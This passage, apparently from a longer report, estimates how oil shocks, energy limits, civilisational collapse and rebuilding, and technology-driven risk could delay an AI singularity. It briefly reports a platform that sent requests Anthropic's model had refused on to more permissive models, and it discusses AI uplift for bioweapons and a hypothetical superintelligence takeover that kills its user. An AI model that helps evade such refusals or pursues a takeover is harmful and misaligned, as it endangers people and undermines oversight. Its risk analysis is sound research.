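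The strait's closure did not visibly slow AI. In May, during the eleventh week of the closure, the technology-heavy Nasdaq share index reached a record, according to *AI Capex Doesn't Care About the Strait Today*, from the investment newsletter Renegade Resources. The steep improvement in OpenAI's pretraining scores came in the same year. The newsletter predicted that more expensive materials would raise the cost of data centres by 15% to 25% per megawatt in 2027. At a 25% rise, a fixed budget would buy a fifth less capacity. If effective compute grows sixfold a year, as assumed earlier, that would delay AI by about six weeks.

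A shortage of natural gas threatens AI more directly than a shortage of oil. Taiwan generates over 40% of its electricity from imported gas and keeps only a couple of weeks' supply. Before the war, it bought a large share of that gas from Qatar, whose exports pass through the same strait. Two of Qatar's gas-liquefaction units will take three to five years to rebuild, by the newsletter's estimate. A long blackout in Taiwan would stop the world's most important chip factories.

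### What Limits to Growth can show

A broader version of the peak oil argument comes from *The Limits to Growth* (1972), a study by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for the Club of Rome. Their computer model, World3, links population, capital, farming, pollution and non-renewable resources. In its best-known scenario, the "standard run", industry must put more and more capital into obtaining resources, until it can no longer replace worn-out machines. Industrial output starts falling in the mid-2020s and population in the mid-2030s, according to the website Resilience. When the researchers doubled the initial resources, the model still collapsed, this time from pollution.

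Several later studies compared the model with real data. Herrington (2021), in *Update to limits to growth*, found that two scenarios fitted best, though the differences in fit between scenarios were often small. Growth stops within about a decade in both, but only one ends in collapse; in the other, technology limits the damage.

Nebel, Kling and colleagues (2023) went further in *Recalibration of limits to growth* and changed the model to fit the data. They had a computer repeatedly adjust 35 of its parameters to bring it closer to eight sets of figures, such as population, food and industrial output. The total error was 18% lower than in the standard run. The new version still shows a collapse, but most of the peaks are somewhat higher and come a few years later.

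That is less worrying than it sounds, because the fit improved largely for industrial output and pollution. The fit for non-renewable resources, whose depletion causes the collapse in the standard run, became slightly worse, and the error for human welfare doubled. Nobody knows the total stock of resources, so Nebel and colleagues used fossil fuel consumption as a stand-in. As with Hubbert's curve, how fast people use a resource during the years of growth is very weak evidence of how much is left.

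World3 also treats all non-renewable resources as a single stock, so it cannot represent a switch from scarce oil to plentiful sunlight. Economists have long complained that it underestimates how much high prices lead people to find substitutes. The model shows convincingly that a system with long delays can overshoot its limits before anyone reacts, but it can't show that the world is about to do so, because all the data used to calibrate it come from before the predicted fall. If industrial output is still rising in the mid-2030s, the recalibrated version will have failed its most important test.

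### Electricity matters more than oil

Data centres run on electricity, and oil generates only about 3% of the world's electricity. The IEA estimated in 2025 that data centres had used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, 1.5% of all electricity, and would use about 945 by 2030. Even if oil-fired power stations had supplied all 415 terawatt-hours, they would have burned about 1.7 million barrels a day, less than 2% of world oil production.

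AI companies can also outbid almost anyone for power. Suppose a one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $40 billion, mostly for chips, and runs for five years. At $60 a megawatt-hour, its electricity costs about $2.6 billion over that time. Doubling the price of electricity would raise the total cost by only 6%.

Getting a grid connection is the harder problem. The typical American power plant completed in 2023 started operating about five years after requesting one. In Ireland, where data centres used 22% of metered electricity in 2024, the grid operator stopped accepting most new ones around Dublin for several years. Residents also object to data centres, usually because of electricity bills, water use or noise. According to the monitoring group Data Center Watch, local opposition blocked or delayed $98 billion of American projects in about three months of 2025.

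The response to the oil shock could make the queues longer. Countries that want to import less oil are encouraging electric cars and electric heating, which need the same grids as data centres. The IEA expects electricity to grow from about 23% of final energy use to nearly 30%, but it warns that weak grids could slow this. According to the Institute for Energy Research's *IEA Refocuses on Energy Security After Years of Climate Change Nonsense* (2026), nearly 90 gigawatts of nuclear capacity were under construction in mid-2026. That is enough to produce about 700 terawatt-hours a year, but reactors take many years to build and a lot of these are in China. Some AI companies have avoided the queues by installing gas turbines beside their data centres.

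If such limits cut the growth of computing power from 100% a year to 50% for five years, AI progress would be delayed by about ten months, or nearly a year and a half if the slower growth also held back work on algorithms. More efficient chips would reduce the delay, since they do more calculations with the same electricity.

Even if a long decline in oil production depressed the world economy so badly that computing power grew by only 50% a year for a decade, it would delay a singularity by only about one and a half to three years. An oil shortage would therefore probably slow growth rather than cause a collapse. The main exception is a war over the remaining oil in which nuclear weapons caused the collapse. Oil could also matter a great deal after a collapse with some other cause, because survivors would have to rebuild without the easily reached fuel that powered the first industrial revolution.

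## How long would a collapsed civilisation take to rebuild?

Survivors of a worldwide collapse would have to restore industry and research before anyone could resume work on AI, so each year of rebuilding would add about a year to the wait for a singularity. Estimates of the recovery time run from about a century to 33,000 years, partly because researchers disagree about how much people would lose and how hard it is to build an industrial society when its builders already know it is possible.

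### What earlier collapses took to repair

Between about 1200 and 1150 BC, the Mycenaean kingdoms of Greece and the Hittite empire in what is now Turkey fell, while Egypt and Assyria survived in weakened form. The Greeks stopped writing for roughly 400 years, then adapted the alphabet of the Phoenicians, a trading people whose cities had survived. Nobody could read the old Greek script again until 1952.

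Rome had over a million inhabitants at its height but shrank to a few tens of thousands after the western empire fell. It did not pass its old peak until the 1930s, about 1,400 years later, according to Happier World's *What If 99% of Humanity Vanished?*. Europeans overtook much of Roman technology long before then, so that figure makes the recovery look slower than it was. A commenter on RWallace's *Why safety is not safe* (2009) pointed out that the Dark Ages brought better ploughs, harnesses and water wheels. Some skills took far longer to return. Luisa Rodriguez, who studied recovery from collapse in 2019 and 2020, gives the example of concrete, which builders largely forgot how to make until 1824, although the Pantheon's concrete dome stood in Rome the whole time. Scholars in Constantinople and the Islamic world preserved much of Greek science, and western Europeans translated much of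 it into Latin in the twelfth century.

The Maya cities of the southern lowlands, in and around modern Guatemala, never recovered. Their kings stopped putting up dated monuments between about 800 and 910, probably amid drought and war, and the population dwindled. When the Spanish arrived six centuries later, forest covered most of the ruins. Maya cities further north kept their writing and calendar, so the knowledge survived, but people had no strong reason to go back.

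West Germany and Japan, by contrast, took only about a decade to recover after 1945. The atomic bomb killed around 140,000 people in Hiroshima and damaged or destroyed nine-tenths of its buildings, yet a bank reopened and some trains ran within days. The city's population passed its level before the bombing within a decade. Both countries still had their engineers, schools and civil servants, and they received American aid. Their recovery shows how quickly skilled people can replace buildings and machines, but not how long a society would take to regain lost skills.

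This record is hard to apply to a global collapse because, as Bostrom observed, every past collapse was local. The Greeks, the medieval Europeans and the post-war Japanese could all learn from societies that had not collapsed. RWallace warned that globalisation may soon leave no such outsiders. After a global collapse, survivors could learn only from one another, their libraries and the ruins.

Archaeologists have a longer record of how simpler societies recovered. They can estimate past populations from the number of radiocarbon-dated remains. Jehn (2024) describes a study that combined 16 sets of such data covering 30,000 years. Most declines in population took 100 to 500 years to reverse, and the longest took about 2,000. Societies that had suffered frequent declines recovered faster, so Jehn suspects that modern civilisation, which has had few, might recover slowly. These figures cover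 only the first part of a modern recovery, since rebuilding an electronics industry is much harder than restoring a population of farmers.

### Would survivors want to rebuild?

The archaeologist Joseph Tainter defined collapse as a rapid and significant loss of an established level of social and political complexity, according to Roman's *Theories and Models*. In Tainter's account, societies solve their problems by adding officials, soldiers and public works. Each addition tends to cost more and achieve less than the one before, until the society has nothing in reserve for the next crisis. Rome's later emperors, for example, paid their armies by raising taxes and putting less silver in the coins, and some farmers abandoned their land.

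Luke Kemp, a researcher at Cambridge, blames inequality more. In *Goliath's Curse* (2025), which draws on more than 400 societies over 5,000 years, he argues that ruling elites extract so much from everyone else that a war, a drought or a disease can make a society collapse. Ordinary people were often healthier after a collapse. Kemp expects a modern one to be much worse, because states now have nuclear weapons and most people can no longer feed themselves by going back to the land.

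If Tainter or Kemp is right, survivors might be in no hurry to rebuild large states, which would lengthen the recovery. They would still want better ploughs, pumps and medicines, which are useful without large states. Survivors might also reject technology because it had ruined the world, but Rodriguez thought this would cause at most a modest delay, because every group on Earth would have to keep to the decision, and any group that broke it would gain an advantage. Kemp's worry about food applies more to some countries than others. About a quarter of the world's workers still farm, many of them with few machines, so farming would probably continue somewhere.

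### Estimates of the recovery time

Jehn estimated the recovery time by adding up how long each stage of development usually took.

| Stage | Typical time | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering to established farming | 2,000 years | Early farming in the Near East |
| Early farming to a complex pre-industrial society | 2,500 years | Historical records from 23 regions |
| Pre-industrial society to a rich industrial one | 500 years | The falling share of workers in farming |

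The total is about 5,000 years, with a range of 3,400 to 8,500. Survivors who kept farming could skip the first row, and those who also kept towns, metalworking and writing could skip most of the second. The stage in the last row can go much faster with help. China cut the share of its workforce in farming from about 80% to 25% in 50 years, using technology that other countries had already developed. Jehn thinks survivors would lack such help and need the full 500 years. A figure between 50 and 500 years seems more likely, because they would still have the designs, even with no foreign factories to buy machines from.

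Rodriguez used a different method for a case in which people lose both industry and farming. She expected farming to return within years, because people in several parts of the world took it up independently once the climate had settled after the last ice age. For the step from farming to industry, she assumed an average of 10,000 years, roughly what it took the first time. She then estimated how much each difference between the past and a post-collapse world would speed up or slow down this step.

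| Factor | Effect on the speed of recovery |
|---|---|
| Depleted resources, but leftover tools and materials | 0.5 to 1.5 times |
| Surviving knowledge | 1.1 to 2 times |
| Faster population growth | 1.1 to 3 times |
| Surviving institutions and values | 5 to 10 times |
| Hostility to technology | 0.9 to 1 times |

Multiplying these factors together makes recovery about 3 to 90 times as fast, which reduces 10,000 years to between 100 and 3,700. In a pessimistic version, the first Industrial Revolution came unusually early by luck and the true average is 90,000 years. Recovery then takes 1,000 to 33,000 years.

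Both ranges are too narrow, because Rodriguez divided only the average by the speed-ups. In her model, the step from farming to industry could take 500 to 30,000 years, and dividing that whole range gives between 6 and 11,000 years. The result also depends heavily on institutions and values, the factor she was least sure of. Without that factor, the best-case range becomes about 1,100 to 18,000 years.

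On the other hand, a factor of at most two for knowledge looks too low. The model treats industry as arriving by chance, as it might when nobody knows it is possible. People who have seen a steam engine, or a drawing of one in a book, would know that it is possible. Rodriguez published the draft with a warning that parts of it were probably wrong.

In *What We Owe the Future*, the philosopher William MacAskill considered a catastrophe that kills 99% of humanity. That would leave 80 million people, about as many as lived in 2500 BC, but they would have machines to copy and libraries to read. A Happier World's summary of his chapter concludes that they would probably industrialise again, though it could take centuries. Ord made a similar case in *The Precipice*, where he counted at least seven separate beginnings of civilisation and noted that survivors would inherit domesticated plants and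 animals and could reforge iron from old railings instead of smelting it from ore. This is good evidence that people would rebuild cities and states, but none of the seven beginnings led to industry independently.

### What could go wrong

Haydn Belfield, who has written a book chapter on recovery, commented on A Happier World's video that an unrecoverable collapse is unlikely but that nobody can rule it out. He thought the more important question was which political and ethical systems would dominate the recovered world. Those systems could also affect when a singularity happens, because a rebuilt civilisation might be able to develop AI but have a government that forbids it.

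Small populations can lose skills even when nothing destroys their tools. The inhabitants of the Torres Islands in the Pacific forgot how to make seaworthy canoes and were cut off for generations. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich explains such losses by arguing that most pupils end up slightly worse than their teacher and only a few do better. A skill can die out when a population is too small to produce enough of those better pupils.

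Surviving books would help a great deal. The world has about 2.6 million libraries, and Rodriguez estimates that some 80,000 of them are in countries that would probably stay out of a nuclear war and that have very dry regions, where paper lasts longest. After the Second World War, the president of Harvard asked his chief librarian about microfilming the records of civilisation and burying copies around the country. The librarian drew up a plan for 500,000 volumes, but they dropped it, partly because university towns that escaped the bombs would keep their books.

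The books that survive a collapse may not explain how to rebuild. Lewis Dartnell, who wrote *The Knowledge*, a guide to rebuilding civilisation, told 80,000 Hours that library books mostly explain how people do things now, not how to reach that point from nothing. He would prefer a manual that leads readers through the steps in order. Knowing a few simple facts could save centuries. Dartnell made glass in a weekend from sand, chalk and soda ash, and thinks the ancient Romans could have built a microscope and discovered germs if somebody had told them how.

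The Industrial Revolution may also have been a lucky accident, since it happened only once. Rodriguez notes that this is weak evidence, because British methods spread so quickly that no other country had time to invent them independently. Song China had printing, blast furnaces and water-powered textile machines by about 1100, but its growth stalled in the thirteenth century. Some historians think China came close to industrialising, while others think only Britain had the right mix of cheap coal, high wages and a culture of invention. Survivors would not need to repeat the inventions, but they might lack cheap coal, and a small population would buy few factory goods.

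The climate could be a more serious obstacle. People lived for some 200,000 years without farming, and the leading explanation for why they began is that the climate became warm and stable about 11,700 years ago. By the time Rodriguez published her draft, she thought lasting stagnation was somewhat more likely than she had before, mainly because extreme global warming could make farming difficult for a very long time. Warming would have to ruin farming almost everywhere to prevent a recovery altogether, since a single region that recovered could eventually repopulate the others.

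A second disaster during the rebuilding would delay recovery further. Surviving governments might fight over what was left, perhaps with nuclear weapons. Rodriguez thinks there are enough natural resources for one recovery or even a few, but she is much less confident that there are enough for many.

### Rebuilding without easy coal and oil

Britain industrialised with coal that miners could reach by hand, but much of the world's easiest-to-reach coal and oil is now gone. In a 2015 *Aeon* essay, Dartnell asked whether people could build an industrial civilisation without fossil fuels. Long Now quotes his answer as "maybe – but it would be extremely difficult".

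Survivors would probably have some coal. Dartnell told 80,000 Hours that plenty remains close enough to the surface for open-cast mining, in China and Russia for example. Rodriguez points to one surface mine in Wyoming that produced about 100 million tons in 2018, twice Britain's output in 1850. But few people live near it, and its coal is unsuitable for making coke, the fuel of modern blast furnaces. The easily reached coal may also be gone if the collapse comes a century or two from now. Oil would be much scarcer, apart from whatever was left in storage tanks.

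Without fossil fuels, a rebuilding society would find heat harder to supply than mechanical power. Windmills and water wheels can drive machinery directly, or turn generators once people know how to wind copper wire around an iron core. One traditional windmill fitted with a generator produced over 50,000 kilowatt-hours a year, slightly more than the total energy use of one average European. But making iron, glass, cement, lime and brick requires temperatures from about 900°C to well over 1,400°C. Mirrors can concentrate sunlight to produce high temperatures, but Dartnell, in passages reproduced in Isegoria's *Can civilisation reboot without fossil fuels?* (2015), acknowledges that it is difficult to heat a blast furnace that way and concludes that an industrial society has to burn something.

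A rebuilding society could use charcoal instead of coal for most purposes. Charcoal burns hot enough to smelt iron, and Brazilian companies still use it to make steel, but growing the wood takes a lot of land. Dartnell told 80,000 Hours that Britain had cut down the forests near its towns as early as the Elizabethan age, and that the rising price of wood pushed people towards coal. After a collapse, trees would grow back over abandoned fields within a decade or two, so a small population would have plenty of wood. As the population grew, farms and woodland would compete for land again. Wood could therefore fuel an early industrial society, but not a large modern one.

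Scrap would also save a lot of fuel. The world's buildings, vehicles and machines contain roughly 30 billion tonnes of steel, nearly 400 tonnes for each of 80 million survivors. The steel in bridges and skyscrapers is concentrated enough to be worth collecting. Some commenters on RWallace's post objected that used metal is too scattered, which is a fair point about the rare elements in electronics. Dartnell notes that even badly rusted steel would be a very rich ore.

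Dartnell may be too pessimistic about the later stages, because electricity can produce very high temperatures. Electric furnaces already melt much of the world's scrap steel, and Norwegian factories were using hydroelectric power to make nitrogen fertiliser from air before the First World War. Gizmodo's *Could Post-Apocalyptic Humans Reboot Civilization Without Fossil Fuels?* points out that crude oil is also the raw material for many plastics and pesticides. But heating wood in a closed container yields methanol, acetone and tar, which could replace oil in making some of these products. A shortage of fossil fuels would slow rebuilding, perhaps by many decades, and make it more expensive, but not impossible.

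### From farming back to advanced chips

Before a society can make computer chips, it must free some people from farming. Rodriguez thinks that survivors with good tools, crop rotation and a basic understanding of soil could reach the point where each farm worker feeds five other people. Those five could then work on metals, machines, electricity and chemicals, and eventually on electronics. The industrial stages took about 300 years the first time.

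| Stage | First time round | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Practical steam engine to public power stations | 1712 to 1882 | 170 |
| Power stations to the transistor | 1882 to 1947 | 65 |
| Transistor to the microprocessor | 1947 to 1971 | 24 |
| Microprocessor to chips that train large language models | 1971 to 2020 | 49 |

Survivors with good records could skip much of the 170 years in the first row, many of which went into discovering how electricity and heat work. They could go straight from water wheels to generators, and use steam only where rivers were too small. They could also avoid every dead-end chip design. Old machines would save time too. Accurate machine tools require precise metal screws, which first took two or three centuries of gradual improvement to make, but survivors could use a single good one from a ruined workshop to cut many more.

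The later steps are harder to skip. Dartnell rejects leaping directly to solar power because solar panels need ultra-pure silicon, much like that in computer chips, and purifying it requires an advanced chemical industry. Modern chip factories also depend on computers to control their machines and design their products, so each generation of chips helps to make the next. Much of the necessary knowledge is in engineers' heads or on company servers, not in libraries. When the designer Thomas Thwaites tried to build an ordinary toaster from raw materials, it worked for a total of thirty seconds.

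South Korea shows how quickly a poor country can develop advanced industry with outside help. It was one of the world's poorest countries in 1960, but by the early 1990s one of its companies, Samsung, was the world's largest maker of memory chips. However, Samsung could buy foreign equipment and sell to foreign customers, which a society recovering from a global collapse could not do.

Population also limits how fast a civilisation could rebuild. Nobody knows how many people an advanced chip industry needs, but the world had about 2.5 billion when the transistor was new. If the population grew by 1% a year, 800 million survivors would reach that number in about 115 years, 80 million in about 350, and 800,000 in about 810. Growth of 2% a year, which the world briefly reached in the 1960s, would halve those times. Robots might reduce the need for workers, but survivors would have to build them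 first.

Existing AI could speed up rebuilding if people kept some computers running. A language model on a salvaged computer could answer questions about soil, medicine or metallurgy for people with no teacher. But chips and hard drives wear out, so this help might last only a few decades unless survivors stored spare machines somewhere dry.

### Light, deep and near-total collapse

In an interview in 80,000 Hours' *Rebuilding after apocalypse* (2025), Rodriguez describes catastrophes that kill 50%, 90% and 99.99% of humanity. Recovery time depends on what else survives as well as on how many people die, so the ranges below reflect both. They are rough judgements based on the evidence above.

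| Collapse | What is left | Recovery time (inferred) |
|---|---|---|
| Light | About half of humanity, with most factories, power stations and libraries intact | 30 to 100 years |
| Deep | Between 1% and 10% of humanity, with many cities in ruins, but farming and reading continue | 150 to 500 years |
| Near-total | About 800,000 people in scattered groups, most of whom lose farming or reading | 1,000 to 10,000 years, or never |

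After a light collapse, many people who had worked in industry would still be alive to restart it. Germany and Japan rebuilt in about a decade, and industrialisation in China and South Korea took 30 to 50 years. Recovery would probably take longer than it did in those countries because no outside country could help. One commenter on Rodriguez's draft expected that if billions survived, they would have much of twentieth-century technology within ten years. That may be right for electric light and tractors, but restoring the chip industry would take much longer.

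For a deep collapse, the low end is about half the 300 years it took to get from steam engines to AI chips, on the assumption that surviving records would speed up rebuilding. The high end is Jehn's figure for industrialising without help, and allows for scarce fuel and slow population growth. Most of the people who knew how to run factories would die before anyone could rebuild one, so their grandchildren would have to learn from books.

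Near-total collapse has the widest range of recovery times because recovery depends on whether at least one group keeps both farming and reading. Such a group could grow and teach others, and recovery might then take about a thousand years, mostly to regrow the population. If no group kept both, survivors would have to repeat most of Jehn's 5,000 years, and by the time they reinvented writing, the old books would have rotted or be in languages nobody could read.

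## Does technological progress itself raise the risk of collapse?

Research that produces better computers also produces better weapons, so technological progress may itself raise the risk of collapse. This link is missing from the claim that a singularity will come unless we destroy ourselves, and from the model of interrupted progress, which kept the yearly risk of collapse constant as technology advanced. If each step towards superintelligence made collapse more likely, civilisations might usually collapse before reaching it, even if it was possible to build.

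### An urn of inventions

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. The balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot uninvent a technology, and Bostrom thinks they have avoided a black ball through luck rather than wise policy.

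He imagines that after the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, it turned out that anyone could make an atomic bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Governments could not have kept the secret for long or confiscated all the glass, and somebody would have destroyed a city out of hatred, greed or curiosity. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make, but nobody knew that in advance.

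According to the vulnerable world hypothesis, continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, police cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, no institution can reliably make countries co-operate, and a few people would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. Devastation, which has a lower threshold than collapse, means the death of at least 15% of humanity or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

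Bostrom describes four ways in which a technology could do this:

- It makes mass destruction easy for small groups, like the bomb made of glass.
- It gives powerful governments a strong reason to cause mass destruction, for example by making a nuclear first strike safe.
- It tempts millions of people to do slight damage that adds up, as a much worse form of global warming would.
- It carries a hidden danger. In 1954 American scientists expected a test bomb to yield 6 megatons, and it yielded 15.

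Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to feel confident that it is false. A black ball would prevent a singularity only if people drew it before they built superintelligence. In his story, survivors who rebuilt would rediscover the bomb once they could make sheet glass and electricity again, so it might prevent a singularity repeatedly, and an endless cycle of collapse and recovery would need a recurring cause of this kind.

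In his 2009 conversation with Aaronson, Yudkowsky proposed a "Moore's Law of Mad Science", under which the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. He was warning that cheaper computing would let less capable people build AI. Suppose the minimum were 160 today, which about 1 person in 30,000 reaches. After 45 years it would be 130, which about 1 in 44 reaches, so roughly 700 times as many people would be intelligent enough. The joke leaves out materials, practical skill and defences, which matter as much as intelligence.

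### What AI has changed so far

Biology is the best test of the joke, because AI might replace the expertise an attacker lacks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices who worked with AI for up to 13 hours beat experts on several computer-based tests. One widely used test asks 322 questions about virology experiments that have gone wrong. The novices apparently didn't get the models' full performance on it. Experts averaged 22% on portions of the test, novices with AI 28%, and the latest models by themselves 55% to 61%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*.

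Laboratory work gave a different result. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 153 people with little experience attempted tasks relevant to producing a virus. Four of those with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of those who had only the internet. A later analysis of the transcripts, listed in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*, found that the models had often given wrong advice. The novices were therefore held back by bad advice as well as by their lack of hands-on skill, and better models could correct the advice.

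Britain's AI Security Institute was already more worried in December 2025. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports the institute's finding that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus. It also reports that the institute's internal studies found that novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with AI. A more recent trial, in Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), found that neither of two models materially helped novices, but it was small and involved no laboratory work.

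Anthropic disrupted five cases of AI use between December 2025 and August 2026 that could have supported biological weapons, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research*. In one case, a platform took requests that Anthropic's model had refused and sent them to other companies' more permissive models. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* found no public evidence that an AI agent has started a biological weapons project by itself.

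AI has therefore made lack of knowledge less of an obstacle to a biological attack, and lack of practical skill is probably starting to matter less too. AI also helps defenders. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that Britain has put £100 million into a laboratory that will use AI to develop medicines and to stop AI being misused for weapons. But defenders have the harder task, because a single successful attack can force them to get a vaccine to billions of people.

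The British institute found that the length of cybersecurity task AI could complete unaided was doubling every eight months. A cyberattack would leave most factories intact and all the engineers alive, so it seems more likely to start a war than to bring down civilisation directly. The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reports research showing that Boko Haram militants had used several AI tools, including to design explosive devices.

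### Racing into a war

By the mid-1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union could each retaliate after a surprise nuclear attack. Missile submarines made retaliation more certain because the other side could not reliably find them. Bostrom notes that before then, American war plans leaned much more towards striking first in a crisis. A technology that made submarines easy to track would bring back the pressure to strike first. AI that detects faint signals in ocean sensor data might do this, unless submarines became quieter at the same pace.

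A race for superintelligence could create a similar pressure before anyone had built the machine. Suppose a government thinks a rival is a year from success and sees a 50% chance that it would then be at the rival's mercy forever. If it also thinks a war would be a fifth as bad as permanent subjection, attacking the rival's data centres looks like the better choice. The war would destroy chips and power stations that both sides needed. By the earlier estimates, it would delay a singularity by two or three years if the world lost only Taiwan's chips, and by decades or more if it became a full nuclear war.

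That calculation requires the attacker to be unusually confident. Governments don't know how close their rivals are, developers can keep copies of their models elsewhere, and a nuclear power can retaliate. These are good reasons to expect sabotage before open war, though sabotage can escalate.

Fear of a rival also leads people to accept dangers they would otherwise refuse. Bostrom imagines that the Manhattan Project's scientists had found a 1% chance that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, and needed ten years to rule it out. He suspects its leaders might have tested the bomb anyway, because Germany might not have waited.

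### A takeover would come after a singularity

A takeover by an AI that had improved itself to superintelligence would be a terrible outcome of a singularity, although people often list AI takeover among the ways humanity might destroy itself before one happens.

In his 2002 paper, Bostrom gives the example of a superintelligence that, when asked to solve a mathematical problem, turns the solar system into a giant calculator and kills the person who asked. He classes such cases as either sudden extinction or a badly limited posthuman future. His separate category for futures in which people live on but never get beyond the human condition includes resource depletion, a misguided world government that stops technological progress, and technology that proves too difficult. He also thought it misguided to put the total chance of an existential disaster below 25%. That total includes disasters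 caused by superintelligence, so it would be a mistake to subtract all of it from the chance of a singularity.

The one exception is an AI well short of superintelligence, which might cause an ordinary collapse by helping to kill most people or wreck the power grid, and then ceasing to work for lack of electricity and spare parts.

### The danger of standing still

The opposite worry is that caution could be more dangerous than progress. *Why safety is not safe* begins in the year 3009 with a librarian who travels by horse and cart, trying to find out why an earlier civilisation disappeared. He fails because no war or plague had destroyed it. The essay's main historical example is China, whose fleets reached East Africa in the fifteenth century but had vanished by the sixteenth, for political reasons that historians still dispute. RWallace, who wrote the essay, argues that people notice deaths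 "in blood and fire" but overlook slow decline, and that humanity may permanently lose its present chance to settle other planets.

China's withdrawal from the oceans shows that an advanced society can stop advancing without a disaster. It isn't evidence that the chance to advance is lost permanently, since other societies carried on and China later caught up. One commenter replied that if the first superintelligence will decide everything, building it correctly matters more than building it soon.

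McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, argued that delaying superintelligence gives people more time to make it safe but prolongs their exposure to other dangers that it could reduce. Delay therefore tends to lower total risk if AI is more dangerous than everything else combined, and to raise it if AI is less dangerous.

### Can faster growth make civilisation safer?

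*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) presents an economic model of the case against technological stagnation. It distinguishes state risk, which comes from technology people already have, such as a stock of nuclear weapons, from transition risk, which comes from developing something new, such as an experiment with an untested virus.

If state risk is the only risk, the chance of survival is e^(−X), where X is the sum of the yearly risks over all future years. Faster progress lowers X by shortening the time spent at each dangerous level of technology. If the yearly risk never falls towards zero, X is infinite and disaster is certain, however fast progress is.

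Suppose civilisation faces a yearly risk of 0.2% for 200 years at the normal pace and is then safe. These numbers are only illustrative.

| Source of the risk | Survival at normal pace | At double pace | If progress stops for ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing technology | 67% | 82% | 0% |
| New technology, in proportion to the pace | 67% | 67% | 100% |
| New technology, with the square of the pace | 67% | 45% | 100% |

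The top row supports moving faster. In the middle row, people run the same dangerous experiments at any pace, so hurrying doesn't change the total risk. In the bottom row, hurrying doubles the total risk.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also explain why the danger might end. Richer people give up more consumption for safety, because an extra purchase matters less to them and they have more to lose. In their model,

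yearly risk = d × A^α × x^β

Here A is the most that people could consume with current technology, x is the share they consume after paying for safety, and d is a constant. The simulation sets α at 1 and β at 2. If technology doubles A and people keep their consumption the same, x halves, and the risk is multiplied by 2 × ¼, so it halves. With sensible policy, risk first rises and then falls, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve.

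In the simulation, the risk is 0.1% a year today and peaks around 2049, and civilisation has a 65% chance of long-term survival. Even with assumptions that favour speed, jumping ahead by ten years of progress raises that chance by only about 0.7 percentage points.

Several changes to the assumptions reverse the result. If β is no larger than α, safety spending cannot keep up with the danger, and disaster is certain unless consumption falls towards zero. If dangerous technology speeds up while safety measures improve on a fixed timetable, faster progress can reduce the chance of survival to zero. The result also depends on policy being close to optimal, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite other researchers who think it is far from optimal. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum discussion of an earlier version, a commenter objected that fear of conquest can drive dangerous spending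 however rich countries become. This is the most serious objection for AI, where rivalry is already intense.

Another commenter in the same discussion expected the yearly risk to drop near zero if growth stopped, because nobody would be inventing new dangers. A reader of *leopold aschenbrenner returns to x risk and growth* added that stagnation might be better if risk is low now and a high peak lies ahead. In the model, any constant risk is eventually fatal, but at 0.01% a year, a stagnant civilisation would take about 4,300 years to accumulate the 35% risk in the simulation.

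The December 2025 version of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's paper concludes that the growth rate with the least total risk is typically above zero and may easily be high. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) quotes the paper's main qualification, that faster growth increases transition risk if danger rises more than proportionally with the rate of experiments. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also say that their result has no bearing on how strictly governments should regulate AI use or whether to slow particular kinds of AI research.

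Only the risk of collapse before a singularity affects its date. If a singularity is thirty years away and the yearly risk of collapse is 0.2%, the chance of reaching it without a collapse is 94%. Doubling the pace of progress raises that chance to 97% if the risk comes from existing technology, but lowers it to 89% if the risk grows with the square of the pace. If a singularity is a thousand years away, the chance is 14%, and doubling the pace raises it to 37% in the first case and lowers it to 2% in the second. The dispute over speed therefore matters much less if the wait is short.

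### The Doomsday argument

Some people have tried to estimate the danger without studying any particular technology. The Doomsday argument uses only the number of people who have lived so far:

1. Think of yourself as a random pick from all the humans who will ever live.
2. Roughly 100 billion people have been born so far.
3. Being among the first 100 billion is much less surprising if 200 billion people will ever live than if 200 trillion will.
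4. So you should think an early end more likely than you otherwise would.

If those were the only two possible totals, and you had given the smaller one a 1% chance, the argument would raise that chance to 91%.

Aaronson gave this argument in *The Singularity Is Far* as one of his reasons for not spending his life on the singularity. He imagined civilisations all over the universe growing exponentially until they exhausted their planets. Most people would live close to the end, because when a population keeps doubling, about half of everyone who ever lives is born during the last doubling. After reading the rebuttals, he kept the argument only as "a certain check on futurian optimism".

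The strongest objection is to the first step. Under the Self-Indication Assumption, your existence is already evidence for theories with more people, which exactly cancels the shift towards an early end. Bostrom instead rejects applying the argument to us because he thinks our situation does not meet some of its conditions.

Even if the argument works, we can learn little from it about a singularity. Michael Vassar pointed out in the comments on Aaronson's post that people might change so much that they no longer belonged to the group being counted. A singularity that ended ordinary human births would fit the argument as well as extinction would. The argument also implies that a long series of collapses and recoveries is unlikely, because many more people would be born.

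The argument also implies little risk over short periods. At 130 million births a year, another 100 billion births would take about 770 years. Applying the elapsed-time rule to births instead of years gives a 96% chance that births continue for more than thirty years, and a 43% chance that they continue for more than a thousand. The argument should therefore hardly change an estimate measured in decades. It would matter more for a wait of a thousand years, but the objections to it are good enough that it deserves only a small weight there too.

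### The Great Filter

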